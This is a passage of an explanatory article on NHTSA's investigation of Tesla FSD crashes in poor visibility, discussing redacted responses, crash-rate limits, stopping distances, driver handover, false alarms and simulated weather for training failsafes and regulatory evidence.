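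NHTSA quotes public claims by Tesla about bad weather, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether each claim is consistent with the system's design and its performance in tests. Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA requested a technical description, the test results, and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash. If the term means using sensor readings before the software processes them, the method could preserve detail that processing discards, but it couldn't undo saturation or stray light in the lens.

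Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The questions on detection distances and training data were still due in August. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed the inquiry but gave no outcome.

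The public may never see Tesla's answers to NHTSA's inquiry. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's web page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidential treatment of its entire reply to a July 2025 follow-up question, so no public version exists.

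### What the crashes can't tell us about training

The nine crashes are weak evidence for or against augmentation. Tesla has not published how it trains FSD, so outsiders don't know whether it uses simulated fog or glare, real recordings from its cars, or both. A crash in glare could happen because the training images contained no glare or only poor imitations of it, or because the sun had wiped out the relevant part of the camera's picture.

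The number of crashes also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how far FSD was driven in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be one per 1.1 million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, but one per 111 million if it were a billion. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not provide this figure. The count of 3.2 million vehicles can't replace it, because many owners of cars that can run FSD may rarely use it or not subscribe.

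The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a 2026 letter, the office of US Senator Markey, a critic of Tesla, argues that the company's automatic reporting can miss some of the worst crashes because a severe impact may destroy the equipment that sends the data.

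NHTSA selected these cases because a car crashed in poor visibility, so they also exclude every drive in which FSD coped with fog or the driver took over in time. To learn whether a change in training helped, investigators would need crash counts and mileage for otherwise similar cars with and without the change, driven in the same conditions. Tesla could in principle collect such data by releasing a new network to a random half of its cars. Crashes are rare, so Tesla would probably have to compare more frequent events, such as late braking or drivers taking over.

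The wording of the alleged defect has also moved away from perception. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026 it has been a failure to detect that the view has degraded and to warn the driver. A car with an excellent detector, trained on every kind of fog, could still have this defect. FSD lost track of some vehicles or never detected them, which suggests that better perception might have helped in some of the crashes, but the inquiry is about what the system should do when perception fails.

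### Noticing a bad view and slowing down

When fog or glare has removed information from the image, a robot has to notice the loss and change what it does. The simplest response is to slow down. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With t at 1.5 seconds and a at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 37 metres from 50 km/h, 74 metres from 80 km/h and 124 metres from 110 km/h. If it can detect a stopped vehicle only 75 metres ahead, 80 km/h is about the limit, and a wet road lowers it further. In these terms, augmentation is worth the extra metres of detection distance that it adds. An improvement from 60 to 75 metres would allow this car to drive at 80 km/h instead of about 70, as long as the software knows how far it can currently detect things.

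Handing over to a driver takes longer. Suppose the system needs 2 seconds to recognise fog and 1 second to issue an alert, and the driver needs 3 seconds to understand the alert and start braking. At 110 km/h, the car travels 183 metres in those 6 seconds and another 78 metres while braking, for a total of 261 metres. Nobody can see an obstacle that far away in fog with 100 metres of visibility, so the system has to issue the alert when it recognises the fog. If it waits until it sees a hazard or loses track of one, the warning comes just before impact, as it did in some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

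A handover also depends on an attentive driver who can see better than the cameras. Glare on a camera may leave the driver's view clear, but dust and fog obscure both. NHTSA thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Digital Trends reports that drivers become less vigilant when automation usually works. It adds that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring won't activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses when the sun is low, so the monitoring may be inactive when the outside cameras perform worst.

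Stopping is safe for a slow delivery robot on a pavement but dangerous on a foggy motorway, where the next driver may not see the stationary car. A drone can hover only while it can estimate its position. A robot has more options if it has another sensor, such as the ultrasound on the palm-sized drone that flew in thick artificial fog. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, to see better in the dark or in poor visibility. Radar may still detect a vehicle ahead that is no longer visible in the camera image.

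False alarms limit how sensitive a failsafe can be. Suppose the view is dangerously bad for 1% of driving time, and the failsafe raises an alarm in 90% of that time but also in 2% of the rest. True alarms take up 0.9% of driving time and false ones about 2%, so the alarm is right for less than a third of the time it is on. Drivers soon ignore such a system, and engineers are tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which delays or suppresses true alarms as well. NHTSA asked Tesla what changes it had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases.

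Data augmentation can help train a failsafe. Adding fog to an image should leave a detector's labels unchanged, but it changes the failsafe's label from "clear" to "degraded". The new label is exact because the program sets the visibility. Fog thick enough to make a distant car's label doubtful still gives the failsafe a good training example. A program can produce thousands of examples at every level of visibility, including rare ones that few people would photograph.

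Two problems are likely. The failsafe may learn to detect signs of simulation, such as a tint or a distant background left clear, instead of the fog itself, and then miss real fog. The second problem arises when the failsafe and the detector share their early layers, as networks on small onboard computers often do. AugMix's consistency term trains a network to give the same output for clean and altered images. If this term is strong enough, it could remove from the shared features the differences that the failsafe relies on. Engineers can test for both problems by checking the failsafe on real foggy, dusty and sunlit drives after every change to the detector's training. They can also give the failsafe access to the raw image.

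The detector's own confidence is not a reliable replacement, since on ACDC a standard segmentation network's confidence was a poor guide to which pixels people could identify. A failsafe that estimates visibility in metres would be more useful, because the speed-control software could use the estimate directly in the stopping-distance formula.

### Simulated weather as evidence for regulators

In this inquiry, which followed crashes, NHTSA asks Tesla for measured detection distances. If Tesla has none, the agency will accept comparable test or validation data or, failing that, a detailed explanation of how and why performance should differ from that in clear conditions. NHTSA also lists simulations among the studies Tesla must hand over, so it doesn't exclude simulated weather. However, its letter sets no required detection distance and no rule for weighing simulated results against measured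 ones.

According to Digital Trends, China published its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. These systems drive the car under certain conditions without constant supervision. Before a vehicle goes on sale, manufacturers will have to set up safety-assurance processes and meet performance requirements for responding to hazards, and outside organisations will carry out confirmatory tests. The standard would not cover FSD (Supervised), which is Level 2 because it needs constant supervision.

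Detection distances from simulated fog are likely to be too long, because the simulation fades the camera's noise along with the scene. A manufacturer could correct for this by adding sensor noise after the fog and rounding the pixel values as the camera does. It could then measure the detection distance for the same objects in real fog at, say, 50, 100 and 200 metres of visibility. If the simulated distances matched at all three, simulation would be a reasonable way to fill in the values between them and to repeat the test after each software update. A manufacturer would need more real measurements for glare and dust before simulation could replace any tests, because their effects depend on the lens, the windscreen and the position of the sun.
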